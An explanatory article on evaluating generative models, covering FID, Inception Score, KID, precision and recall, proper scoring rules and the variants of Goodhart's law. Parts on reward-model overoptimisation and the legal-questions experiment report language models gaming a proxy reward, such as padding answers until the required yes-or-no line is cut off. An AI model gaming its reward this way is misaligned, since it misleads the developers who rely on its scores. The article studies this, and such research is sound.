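# When to optimise a generative-model metric and when only to consult it

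## What the metrics compute and how they are used

A generative model is a program trained on a large collection of real data, such as photographs, sentences or molecules, to produce new examples of the same kind. Mathematically, the model is a probability distribution. Each run draws one sample from it, and training aims to bring it close to the distribution behind the real data. Developers compare generative models with metrics, which are rules for computing a numerical score for a model. The best-known metric for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), for which a lower score is better.

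A generative model is built for a purpose, such as producing images that people find realistic or artificial data that trains a good classifier. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of that purpose. Developers use scores to tune settings, choose between versions and sometimes train the model directly. A score that tracked quality closely when nobody acted on it can stop doing so once they do. How far developers can optimise a metric before this happens depends first on what it computes.

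### Why there is no accuracy figure

An image classifier can be scored by its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. A generator has no equivalent score, because a request for a picture of a dog has no single correct answer. Judging the pictures one at a time is not enough, since a model that returned the same excellent picture on every run would do well despite its lack of variety. A metric therefore has to compare the whole distribution of generated images with that of real ones, and two distributions can differ in infinitely many ways.

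*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) uses a toy problem to show how the choice of metric affects the fitted model. The paper fits a single round bell-shaped distribution to data that fall into several clusters, using three different measures of the distance between distributions. One measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives a wide bell that covers all the data and much empty space. The other two give a bell that covers one cluster and leaves out the rest. Each fit is the best possible by its own measure, and which one is preferable depends on the task. Compression needs some probability for every plausible image, while filling a hole in a photograph may need only one plausible patch.

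The log-likelihood, the oldest candidate for a single figure, is the average logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to real examples left out of training. Higher is better. Perplexity, the usual score for language models, is a rescaled version of it. The negative log-likelihood, in base-2 logarithms, is the average number of bits needed to store an example without loss using a code built from the model. For many models the log-likelihood cannot be computed, and where it can, it is a poor guide to how the samples look.

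Theis and colleagues argued for this by imagining an excellent model mixed with white noise, so that 99% of the samples are noise. The probability of any real image falls at most a hundredfold, so its log-likelihood falls by at most log 100, or about 4.61. Competing models can differ by thousands on the same scale, even on colour photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels. The mixture therefore scores almost as well as the excellent model, although 99% of its samples are noise. Conversely, a lookup table that returns stored training images with a trace of noise gives superb samples but a terrible log-likelihood on new images. Theis and colleagues advised evaluating a model directly on its intended application.

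### FID step by step

Much of the work on image metrics developed around generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks are trained against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator's training loss depends on its discriminator, so the loss is useless for comparing one GAN with another. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proposed FID for such comparisons. FID is computed in three steps.

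1. **Features.** Each image, real or generated, passes through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort the photographs of the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. The last step of the classification is left off. What remains is a list of 2,048 numbers per image, its position in feature space.
2. **Means and covariances.** The real images yield an average feature vector μr and a covariance matrix Σr, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The generated images, customarily 50,000 of them, yield μg and Σg.
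3. **Distance.** A single formula compares the two pairs:

FD = ||μr − μg||² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the average feature vectors. The second, in which Tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is zero when the two covariance matrices are equal and grows as they diverge. For two normal (bell-shaped) distributions, the formula gives the smallest average squared distance that the points of one would have to move to turn it into the other, which is the square of the Fréchet distance. The same formula works on the features of any other network, but the name FID refers to the version that uses Inception features.

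Two distributions are identical if every suitable function has the same average under both. Heusel and colleagues considered polynomials of the features and kept only the first two orders, which give the means and covariances, "for practical reasons". They then tested FID on photographs of celebrities, which they damaged in six ways: random noise, blur, black rectangles, swirling, black and white specks, and mixing in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose with every increase in damage. However, these faults are crude, and a metric that responds to all of them could still fail to rank two good models whose faults are subtle.

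### One dimension, and a fair coin

The formula is easiest to understand with one feature in place of 2,048. The covariance matrices shrink to the variances σr² and σg², the second term becomes σr² + σg² − 2σrσg, and the whole reduces to

FD = (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)²

Suppose the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compare four generators.

| Generator | Mean | Standard deviation | FD | Fault |
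|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Too little variety |
| Wide | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | Too many extreme values |
| Shifted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | Everything slightly off |
| Fair coin paying +1 or −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Only two possible outputs |

The narrow, wide and shifted generators need quite different repairs, and a developer who sees only a score of 0.25 cannot tell which one is needed. The metric fails more seriously on the coin, which gets a perfect score. The coin's average is 0 and each outcome lies exactly one unit from it, so its mean and standard deviation match those of the real data. But if the real data follow a bell curve, most of them lie between −1 and +1, where the coin produces no values.

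The coin example shows a blind spot, which is a difference between real and generated samples that leaves the score unchanged or improves it. Proposition 1 of *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) generalises this. If a measure of discrepancy depends only on means and covariances and equals zero when they agree, then for every distribution with a finite, nonzero covariance there is a different distribution at discrepancy zero from it. The proof uses the normal distribution with the same mean and covariance or, if the original distribution is itself normal, a non-normal one with that mean and covariance.

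Earlier work had already shown the effect in particular cases. *Rethinking FID*, by Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, started with four normal distributions lying on top of one another and moved them steadily apart while holding the overall mean and covariance fixed. The computed Fréchet distance from the starting point stayed at 0.0 throughout. The true distance did not, because the formula is exact only for normal distributions. Inception features are not normally distributed either. On the features of a standard set of 30,000 photographs, three statistical tests all rejected normality with p-values of virtually zero, as one would expect of a network built to separate images into a thousand groups.

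FID's 2,048 features leave less room for such tricks than one feature does. A generator with only k distinct outputs has a covariance matrix of rank at most k − 1, so matching a full-rank covariance in FID's feature space would take at least 2,049 different images, and the coin's two outcomes would not be enough. Yet Chen also reached the blind spot with actual pixels. Starting from noise, he adjusted 512 small images until their mean and covariance came close to those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, against 58.6 for 512 genuine photographs held back for comparison. (Both figures are high by the usual standards because FID comes out too large on small samples.) The experiment shows that images can have a low FID without any recognisable content, though it does not suggest that ordinary generators produce such images, because Chen optimised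 his deliberately.

### The other common metrics

The Inception Score is a year older than FID and uses the same kind of classifier in a different way. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, took the class probabilities p(y|x) that the classifier assigns to a generated image x, and compared them with p(y), the average of those probabilities over all generated images:

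IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) || p(y) ) )

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Inception Score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images together spread over many classes. It runs from 1 to the number of classes, and higher is better. The formula does not use real images. Repetition can inflate the score only if the repeated images still cover many classes. A model with a single perfect picture for each of the 1,000 classes would reach the maximum, while a model with only one picture in all would score 1, the minimum. The warning in the survey *Ten Years of Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2023) that near-identical samples inflate the score therefore applies only to the first kind of repetition. When Heusel and colleagues applied their six kinds of damage, the score fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, improved. *Demystifying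 MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment and found that the score behaved better, so its disregard of real data is the stronger objection to it.

Kernel distances compare real and generated images without fitting a bell curve to their features. They use a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures the similarity of two feature vectors, to compute the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This is the average similarity between pairs of real images, plus the average between pairs of generated images, minus twice the average between a real and a generated image. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the three terms cancel.

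Bińkowski and colleagues introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which applies this to Inception features with the kernel (x·y/d + 1)³, where d is the number of features. The cube makes KID compare skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution, as well as means and covariances. Unlike FID, the usual estimate of KID is right on average at any sample size, so it can fall slightly below zero when the true value is zero. KID still cannot detect differences that appear only beyond the third moment. The fair coin and the bell curve are both symmetric, so their third moments also agree, and the KID between them is zero. The same limit applies in microscopy. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), a benchmark that reports both FID and KID, warns that a low KID need not mean that the predicted images cover the full range of the experimental ones.

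Jayasumana and colleagues changed both the features and the distance in their metric, CMMD. The features come from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, and the distance is MMD with the kernel exp(−||x − y||²/2σ²), where σ is fixed at 10. With this kernel, MMD is zero only when the two feature distributions are identical, so it can distinguish distributions whose means and covariances match. As the four clouds in their experiment separated, MMD rose from 0 to 244.9 while the Fréchet distance did not change. A kernel cannot recover information that the network discards, however, so CMMD cannot distinguish two images with the same CLIP features.

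Precision and recall replace the single number with two. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) introduced them for generators because one-dimensional scores cannot separate different kinds of failure. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) gave a simpler definition in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. They draw a sphere around the feature vector of each real image, just large enough to reach its third-nearest real neighbour, and treat all the spheres together as the region of realistic images. Precision is the share of generated images inside that region. Recall is the share of real images inside the region built the same way around generated images. In the table above, the narrow generator would keep its precision and lose recall, because real values far from 0 fall outside its range, and the wide generator would do the opposite.

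### Five uses, in order of pressure

A project can use the same metric in very different ways. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and Goodhart (2006) kept that wording. Goodhart's law is now usually shortened to say that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, and later writers have distinguished several ways this can happen. For a generative model, the pressure is how strongly a process favours versions with better scores.

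A metric can have large errors and still serve as an alarm for failed training. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) judged that large FIDs indicate failed training quite reliably and that FID is highly dependable for following the progress of a single run. Their paper is otherwise a critique of FID, which gives this concession some weight. In the experiments of Heusel and colleagues, samples from one type of GAN ranged from an FID of 500 down to 13, and an alarm that only has to separate the two ends of that range can tolerate large errors.

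The next use is diagnosis, in which a developer reads a score or a breakdown of it to find out what is wrong, then decides what to do by other means. FID alone is badly suited to this, since a low value may reflect realistic images, varied images or some mixture. Precision and recall are better suited because they separate realism from variety. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues removed a layer designed to increase variety from the face generator StyleGAN, precision rose and recall fell sharply, which confirmed that the layer did what it was designed to do. Diagnosis puts little optimisation pressure on recall as long as nobody starts tuning the model to raise it.

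The third use is choosing among settings or checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Here the score becomes a target. Heusel and colleagues used FID this way in the paper that introduced it, to find workable learning rates and to decide when to stop training. They then reported the best FID for each method, for example 12.5 for their own training rule against 21.4 for the standard one on celebrity faces. Both methods benefited from the same selection, which makes the comparison fairer, but both figures are scores of models selected on FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues later described taking many snapshots and keeping the best as the common approach, and noted that StyleGAN's FID could vary by up to 14% in either direction between consecutive training iterations.

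Selection can also be automated. Bińkowski and colleagues used KID to control the learning rate. In most of their experiments, the program tested every 2,000 steps whether the model's samples were closer to the real data than samples from the model 20,000 steps earlier. If three tests in a row found no improvement, it halved the learning rate.

Ranking, the fourth use, compares systems from different teams. Within a single run, almost everything except the amount of training stays fixed, so a lower FID has few possible explanations. Between systems, the architecture, training data and any borrowed pretrained networks may all differ, and any difference that lowers FID improves a system's rank, regardless of why it lowers FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues made roughly this distinction in 2022. They found that FID improvements from sweeping through settings generally seemed to carry over to better-looking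 results, but warned against comparing sufficiently different architectures or training setups. The first claim rests partly on practitioners' experience, passed on in conversation, and they presented no controlled study of it.

At the top of the scale, the score, or something close to it, becomes the training loss. The optimiser adjusts every parameter of the model to improve the score, over many thousands of steps. A similar early method is the feature matching of Salimans and colleagues, which trains a generator to reproduce the average features of real images. Its loss has the same form as the first term of the Fréchet formula, except that the features come from the discriminator and change as the discriminator learns. On handwritten digits, feature matching helped to produce a strong classifier from few labels, but its samples did not look good. Another technique in the same paper produced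 digits that annotators could barely tell from real ones, but the resulting classifier was worse.

A fixed feature space does not change as the generator is optimised against it. Bińkowski and colleagues wrote that the fixed representations used to train earlier generators on MMD "can easily be tricked", so they retrained the features alongside the generator. Salimans and colleagues gave a similar warning when they proposed the Inception Score. They intended it as a rough guide for models trained by some independent criterion, because optimising it directly would produce adversarial examples, images that the classifier labels confidently but in which a person would not see the labelled object.

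## When improving a score improves the model

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest FID generally seems to help, while optimising images for a classifier's confidence produces adversarial examples. Both treat a score as a target, and the short form of Goodhart's law does not distinguish between them. The law covers several mechanisms. Some only make an improvement smaller than it looks, while others make the result worse. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sorted these mechanisms into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

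### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A score consists of the quality a developer wants plus some error, so choosing models with high scores also means choosing models with favourable errors. When a developer keeps the best of a hundred checkpoints by FID, part of that checkpoint's lead is luck in which images the evaluation sampled. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact metric.

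In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves models into a region where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Developers may have learned the relationship from too narrow a range of models, or it may actually change beyond some point. Ordinary generators with a low FID produce recognisable pictures, but the noise images that Chen optimised pixel by pixel had a low FID without being recognisable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and warns that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate.

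Causal Goodhart occurs when someone relies on a correlation between a score and quality, but acts to change the score without changing the quality. For example, a teacher can raise grades by altering them, without helping students learn more. Similarly, a developer who saves generated images in the same compressed format as the reference photographs may lower FID without improving the generator.

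Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party who knows the metric and has other goals. For example, a team that wants first place on an FID leaderboard may add an ImageNet-trained network to its system because that lowers FID. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this the cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

### Choosing the best of 100 models

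The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let Q be a model's quality and M its score, with higher better for both (FID would enter with a minus sign). Suppose M = Q + E, where Q is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σQ², and the error E is independent of Q and normally distributed with mean zero and variance σE².

Q and M are then jointly normal, so the expected value of Q for a given M lies on a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of Q and M divided by the variance of M. The covariance is σQ², since E contributes nothing to it, and the variance of M is σQ² + σE². Therefore

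E[Q | M = m] = μ + σQ²/(σQ² + σE²) · (m − μ)

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and an approximate version for small bounded errors with any distribution.

When both variances are 1, the fraction is one half. For this case, the table shows how the model we keep, the one with the highest score, is expected to compare with the average model.

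| Models compared | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Half of the winner's lead is luck, so reporting 3.5 as the improvement would be a mistake. *Embedded Agency* calls this problem the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction, which is to shrink the score towards the average by the fraction in the formula. The winner is still the best choice available, and its expected quality rises slowly as the search widens. With a perfect metric, the best of 100 models would have a quality of 2.5, so the noise lowers the winner's expected quality by about 0.7.

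The fraction depends on the candidates as well as on the metric. If the 100 models are checkpoints from a short stretch of one run, their quality may vary far less than the metric's error does. With σQ² = 0.1 and σE² still 1, the winner's expected score is 2.6 above the average, but its expected quality is only 0.2 above. A metric that separates good models from bad ones can therefore be nearly useless for choosing among the best ones. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved a related result for normal errors: the correlation between score and quality within the top-scoring group falls to zero as that group shrinks, but extremely slowly.

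### When one large error wins

The table assumes that the error is normally distributed. Large normal errors are so rare that a very high score almost always requires high quality too. Suppose instead that each model has a 1% chance, whatever its quality, of exploiting a flaw in the metric that adds 10 points to its score. In a contest of 100 models, with variances of 1 as before, at least one model exploits the flaw 63% of the time, and the winner is then one of the models that do. The winner's expected score rises from 3.5 to nearly 8, while its expected quality drops from 1.8 to about 0.8.

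Here every exploit adds the same 10 points, so a wide enough search would again find good models among the exploiters. With a heavy-tailed error, one whose probability falls off more slowly than any exponential, a wider search keeps finding larger errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses errors that are independent of quality. It proves that if the error's tail is heavy enough, and sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the expected quality of the selected cases falls back to the average of all cases as the score required for selection rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead rises without limit.

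Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to raise the score of a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. Developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence from the original language model, to keep the trained one from drifting to outputs where the reward model is unreliable. The penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A language model that very rarely produces an enormously overrated answer can then have a high average reward even though its KL divergence from the original is close to zero.

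Stricter selection on a score can raise quality and then lower it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the case where quality lies evenly between 0 and 1. If the score's errors are exponentially distributed, quality improves up to a point and then stays level however strict the selection, which they call weak Goodhart. If the errors follow a power law, quality improves, then drops sharply to where it would have been without selection, which they call strong Goodhart. The drop occurs because a power-law error that exceeds a large threshold tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. A poor model needs a larger error to pass the selection threshold, so the poor models that pass tend to land further above it than the good ones.

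A rough limit drawn from particular cases is that, if the correlation between score and quality is ρ, selecting a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This limit is too pessimistic for a general rule, because normally distributed errors allow much stricter selection. When quality has a heavier tail than the error, the score becomes an excellent guide to quality among the highest scores.

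Which tail applies is therefore an empirical question, and there is little evidence to answer it. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors, but scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. Neither paper tested an image metric. Most of the results in both papers also assume that quality and error are independent. Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails in practice, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops it.

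A high overall correlation with the true goal does little to make a metric safe to optimise when the metric's error depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm with one adjustable setting, using a metric that underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape a user's preferences. Across 100,000 settings, the metric had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The setting that scored best on the metric reached 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

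### Over-optimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used language models of the GPT-3 generation to measure how quality rises and then falls during optimisation. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

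They applied the pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to raise the proxy score. The distance d from the original model is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Setting the starting score to zero, they found that the gold score R followed these curves:

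Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the later decline, and both depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

One question in the experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest score from a small proxy, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the highest proxy score went to a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Among 30,000, the answer with the highest proxy score had a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages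 over many questions.

Normally distributed errors cannot explain a peak, because under the selection formula expected quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attributed the shortfall in the early gain to regressional Goodhart and the later decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, as the answers moved away from those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. Since the gold standard was itself a network, the curves leave out errors from labels that differ from what people want.

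Later work extended the curves in two directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M behind the proxy. If the true rewards of the possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and the KL divergence may not exceed K, then no method can gain more than

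σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. At best, then, a method can pick the highest of 2pM normal draws, and that maximum grows as slowly as the quality column in the table above.

Their experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gain, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the results are stronger evidence that the gain grows slowly than that it follows √log M exactly. If the √log M law holds, squaring the number of comparisons raises the achievable gain by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the allowance K grow in proportion to log(pM), since a larger allowance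 risks over-optimisation.

### Losses with the right optimum

Every training loss is a proxy, so these problems are not a reason to avoid targets altogether. Few people need to predict the next word of a web page, but lowering the loss on that task has produced very capable language models. Log-likelihood on unseen data has an unusual advantage as a target because only the true distribution maximises its expected value.

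A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%. A rule that pays the forecaster the probability she gave to the actual outcome is improper. A forecast of q then earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) on average, which is highest at q = 1, so exaggeration pays. If she instead loses the negative logarithm of that probability, her average loss is 0.61 for an honest 70% and 0.76 for a forecast of 90%. The same holds for a generative model m of data with true distribution p, as the decomposition in *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) shows:

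expected log loss = H(p) + KL(p || m)

Expected log loss is the entropy H(p) of the true distribution p plus the KL divergence of the model m from p. The entropy does not depend on the model, and the divergence is zero only when m equals p, so developers can train a language model on log loss and report perplexity on unseen text without conflict between loss and metric. Where a model's likelihood is intractable, other strictly proper rules can replace log loss, as in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025). A strictly proper rule requires that the true distribution attain the best score and that no other distribution match it. The Fréchet distance meets only the first condition, because other distributions also attain its minimum of zero.

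A measure with the correct optimum is less helpful when no available model can reach that optimum, as when Theis and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to clustered data. The choice of measure can then matter a great deal, even in one dimension. Suppose half the data follow a bell curve around −3 and half follow one around +3, each with standard deviation 1. The single bell curve with the highest log-likelihood has mean 0 and standard deviation 3.2, and it places a quarter of its samples between −1 and 1, where only 2% of the data lie. A bell curve that covers just the right-hand cluster produces only realistic values, but its average log-likelihood is −10.4, against −2.6 for the wide curve, because it gives almost no probability to half the data. For a purpose that needs realistic samples and little variety, the narrow curve is the better model despite its lower log-likelihood.

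Forecasters face the same choice when they pick a scoring rule for training. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that any strictly proper scoring rule leads to the true distribution as the data grow if the model can represent it, but different rules generally lead to different fits if it can't. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) adds that training minimises the loss on a finite sample, and that gradient descent generally finds a local minimum instead of the global one. Two rules with the same optimum can therefore produce models of very different quality.

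### Conditions for a usable target

A score can guide optimisation if the process cannot reach models that exploit the metric's blind spots. Every metric discussed so far has blind spots, so the safety of optimising one depends on the range of models under comparison. Choosing among 20 checkpoints from one run cannot yield a model that produces noise instead of photographs if none of the 20 does. Training directly on the Fréchet distance can reach a far wider range of models. Even a good estimate of a proper score can have blind spots that the score lacks. Theis and colleagues found, for instance, that the Parzen-window estimate of log-likelihood is fairly easy to exploit. Inspecting the outputs with the very best scores is an easy precaution, since exploits are concentrated among them.

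The data behind the score should be fresh. On its own training examples a model can get a superb log-likelihood by memorising them, and a validation set that has guided hundreds of choices gradually becomes training data too. For a learned proxy, fresh data also means new judgements of the optimised model's current outputs. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their own curve. If developers split a distance d into k equal stages and retrain the proxy before each one, the gold score becomes

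R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The additional β·d·log k offsets part of the decline but leaves α, and so the regressional loss, unchanged. The estimate relies on the untested assumption that α and β stay constant between stages. In a separate experiment, four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons brought no gain, while 8,000 different comparisons brought a substantial one.

Using more samples reduces only the part of the error that comes from sampling. If sampling caused all the error in the example of 100 models, four times as many samples would cut the error's variance from 1 to 0.25 and raise the winner's expected quality from 1.8 to 2.2. For some metrics, no sample is large enough to guarantee a correct ranking. In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026), Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues proved this for the KL divergence. Rare events can determine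 its value. For example, two language models could differ only on one document, which turns up once in a million draws and to which one model gives zero probability. That model's KL divergence would be infinite, but a test set of 10,000 documents would have a 99% chance of not containing that document.

Metrics built from bounded tests, each of which assigns a sample a value between 0 and 1, are safer in this respect. Aiyer and colleagues considered a distance equal to the largest difference between real and generated averages over a class of such tests. Given two models, a finite sample is always enough to pick one whose distance is at most three times the other's, plus a small error. If the class of tests is simple enough, a finite sample can rank the two models as precisely as desired. Log loss is therefore strictly proper but harder to measure, while a bounded metric that is easier to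 measure may miss some differences between real and generated data.

Finally, the winner needs a check whose errors are independent of those that helped it win. In the example of 100 models, a second metric with independent errors would give the winner an average score of 1.8, its true expected quality. A metric with the same errors would give it 3.5 again. Evaluating the winner again on new samples removes sampling luck but not the errors that both evaluations share.

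The check must also be able to detect the failure that occurs. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for case citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy on 320 separate test questions fell from 50% to 7%. The answers had grown until they filled the length limit, which cut off the closing line where the model was supposed to state yes or no. During training, Sahoo and Shenk also tracked correctness, counting +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. This signal stayed near zero because a model that guesses and a model that never answers both average about zero. The failure was visible in the share of responses with a usable answer, which fell from 90% to 11%.

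## Checking that the metric measures what is wanted

In the legal-questions experiment, the correctness signal was the same for a model that guessed and a model that never answered. Developers can look for such weaknesses before they rely on a metric. Validation has four steps: state what the model is for, try the metric on an absurd model, try it on real data damaged in known ways, and compare its scores with people's judgements or with results on the actual task. The first three steps take little effort, but they can only rule a metric out. Evidence in its favour has to come from the fourth, and that evidence applies only to models about as good as the ones compared.

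### Stating the purpose

Two uses of the same generative model can call for different metrics. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, give the example of a model that links recorded speech to words. For speech recognition, the model has to handle any recording, including a noisy one, but for speech synthesis it only has to sound natural, even if there are some voices it never produces. A metric that penalises missing variety therefore suits recognition, but gives too low a score to a model that synthesises natural speech in a limited range of voices.

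Even "variety" needs a definition. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, point out that if a generator's samples spread over all the real data and far beyond, a diversity metric could reasonably give it a high value, because the samples cover everything, or a low one, because few of them land where real data are common. They accept either result if the metric gives it consistently. A developer who wants rare cases represented would probably choose a metric that gives the high value, while one limited to a small synthetic dataset may be better served by a metric that gives the low value.

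A proxy is also pointless if the real quantity is easy to measure. Räisä and colleagues require that a metric stand in for another measure only if that measure is impractical in some way. In 2019, Ravuri and Vinyals could train a classifier on an ImageNet-sized set of generated images in 10 hours for about $15. A team that wants generated images for training a classifier can run that test on its last few candidates, though perhaps not on every checkpoint.

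### Trying an absurd model

If a useless model can match real data on a metric, a good score is no evidence of a good model. The classic example is the Parzen-window estimate, once a common substitute for log-likelihoods that could not be computed. Researchers drew samples from the model, placed a small bell curve on each one, and measured how much probability the combined curves gave to real test images. Theis and colleagues applied this estimate to k-means, an algorithm that sorts the training images into clusters and can return only the average image of each cluster. K-means scored 313 nats (units of natural logarithm, higher is better), while samples from the true distribution scored 243.

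If the images in a cluster lie at an average squared distance of s from their mean, a new image from that cluster also lies at a squared distance of about s from the mean, but about 2s from another randomly chosen member. Cluster averages therefore lie closer to the test images than real images do, and the estimate is higher for samples that lie closer.

An exact log-likelihood avoids this fault, but it can still give a high score to a bad model, such as the mixture of 1% excellent model and 99% noise described earlier. The mixture scores at most 4.61 nats per image below the excellent model alone, whatever the image's size. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference is at most 0.0015 nats per number, too small to show in a score rounded to two decimals.

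Some metrics unrelated to likelihood also fail on the same mixture. Ravuri and Vinyals judge a generator by the accuracy of a classifier trained on its images, and they acknowledge that a generator which often emits noise could still score well. Noise that looks nothing like a real image need not affect how the classifier labels real ones. This generator would have a poor FID, because noise would dominate the average features, but noise optimised for the purpose can have a better FID than real photographs. Testing a metric therefore takes several absurd models, each designed to exploit a suspected weakness of that metric.

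Many molecule generators write SMILES strings, which represent molecules as lines of text. *GuacaMol* (2018), a benchmark for such generators, gives five scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better. *SmileyLlama* lists their definitions. Validity is the share of strings that a chemistry program can read, uniqueness is the share of valid molecules that are distinct, and novelty is the share that do not occur in the training set. The fourth score uses KL divergence to compare the distributions of physical and chemical properties. The fifth is exp(−0.2 × FCD), where FCD is the Fréchet distance in the feature space of ChemNet, a network that processes molecules.

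In 2019, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues tested these scores with a generator called AddCarbon, which picks a training molecule, inserts one carbon atom at a random place in its string, and returns the result if it is valid and new. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* summarises their results.

| Generator | Validity | Novelty | KL score | FCD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
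| Random sampler (copies training molecules) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| LSTM (network that writes strings) | 0.959 | 0.912 | 0.991 | 0.913 |
| AddCarbon | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.871 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.870 | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.863 |
| Graph-based tree search | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.522 | 0.015 |

AddCarbon's uniqueness was 0.999, and among the trained models only the LSTM beat it on the FCD score. Undoing the exponential in that score gives distances of 0.46 for the LSTM, 0.69 for AddCarbon and 21 for the tree search. *GuacaMol* already included the random sampler as a baseline, and the sampler's novelty score of 0 shows that it copies training molecules. But the novelty score penalises only exact copies, so adding one atom to each molecule is enough to raise it from 0 to 1.

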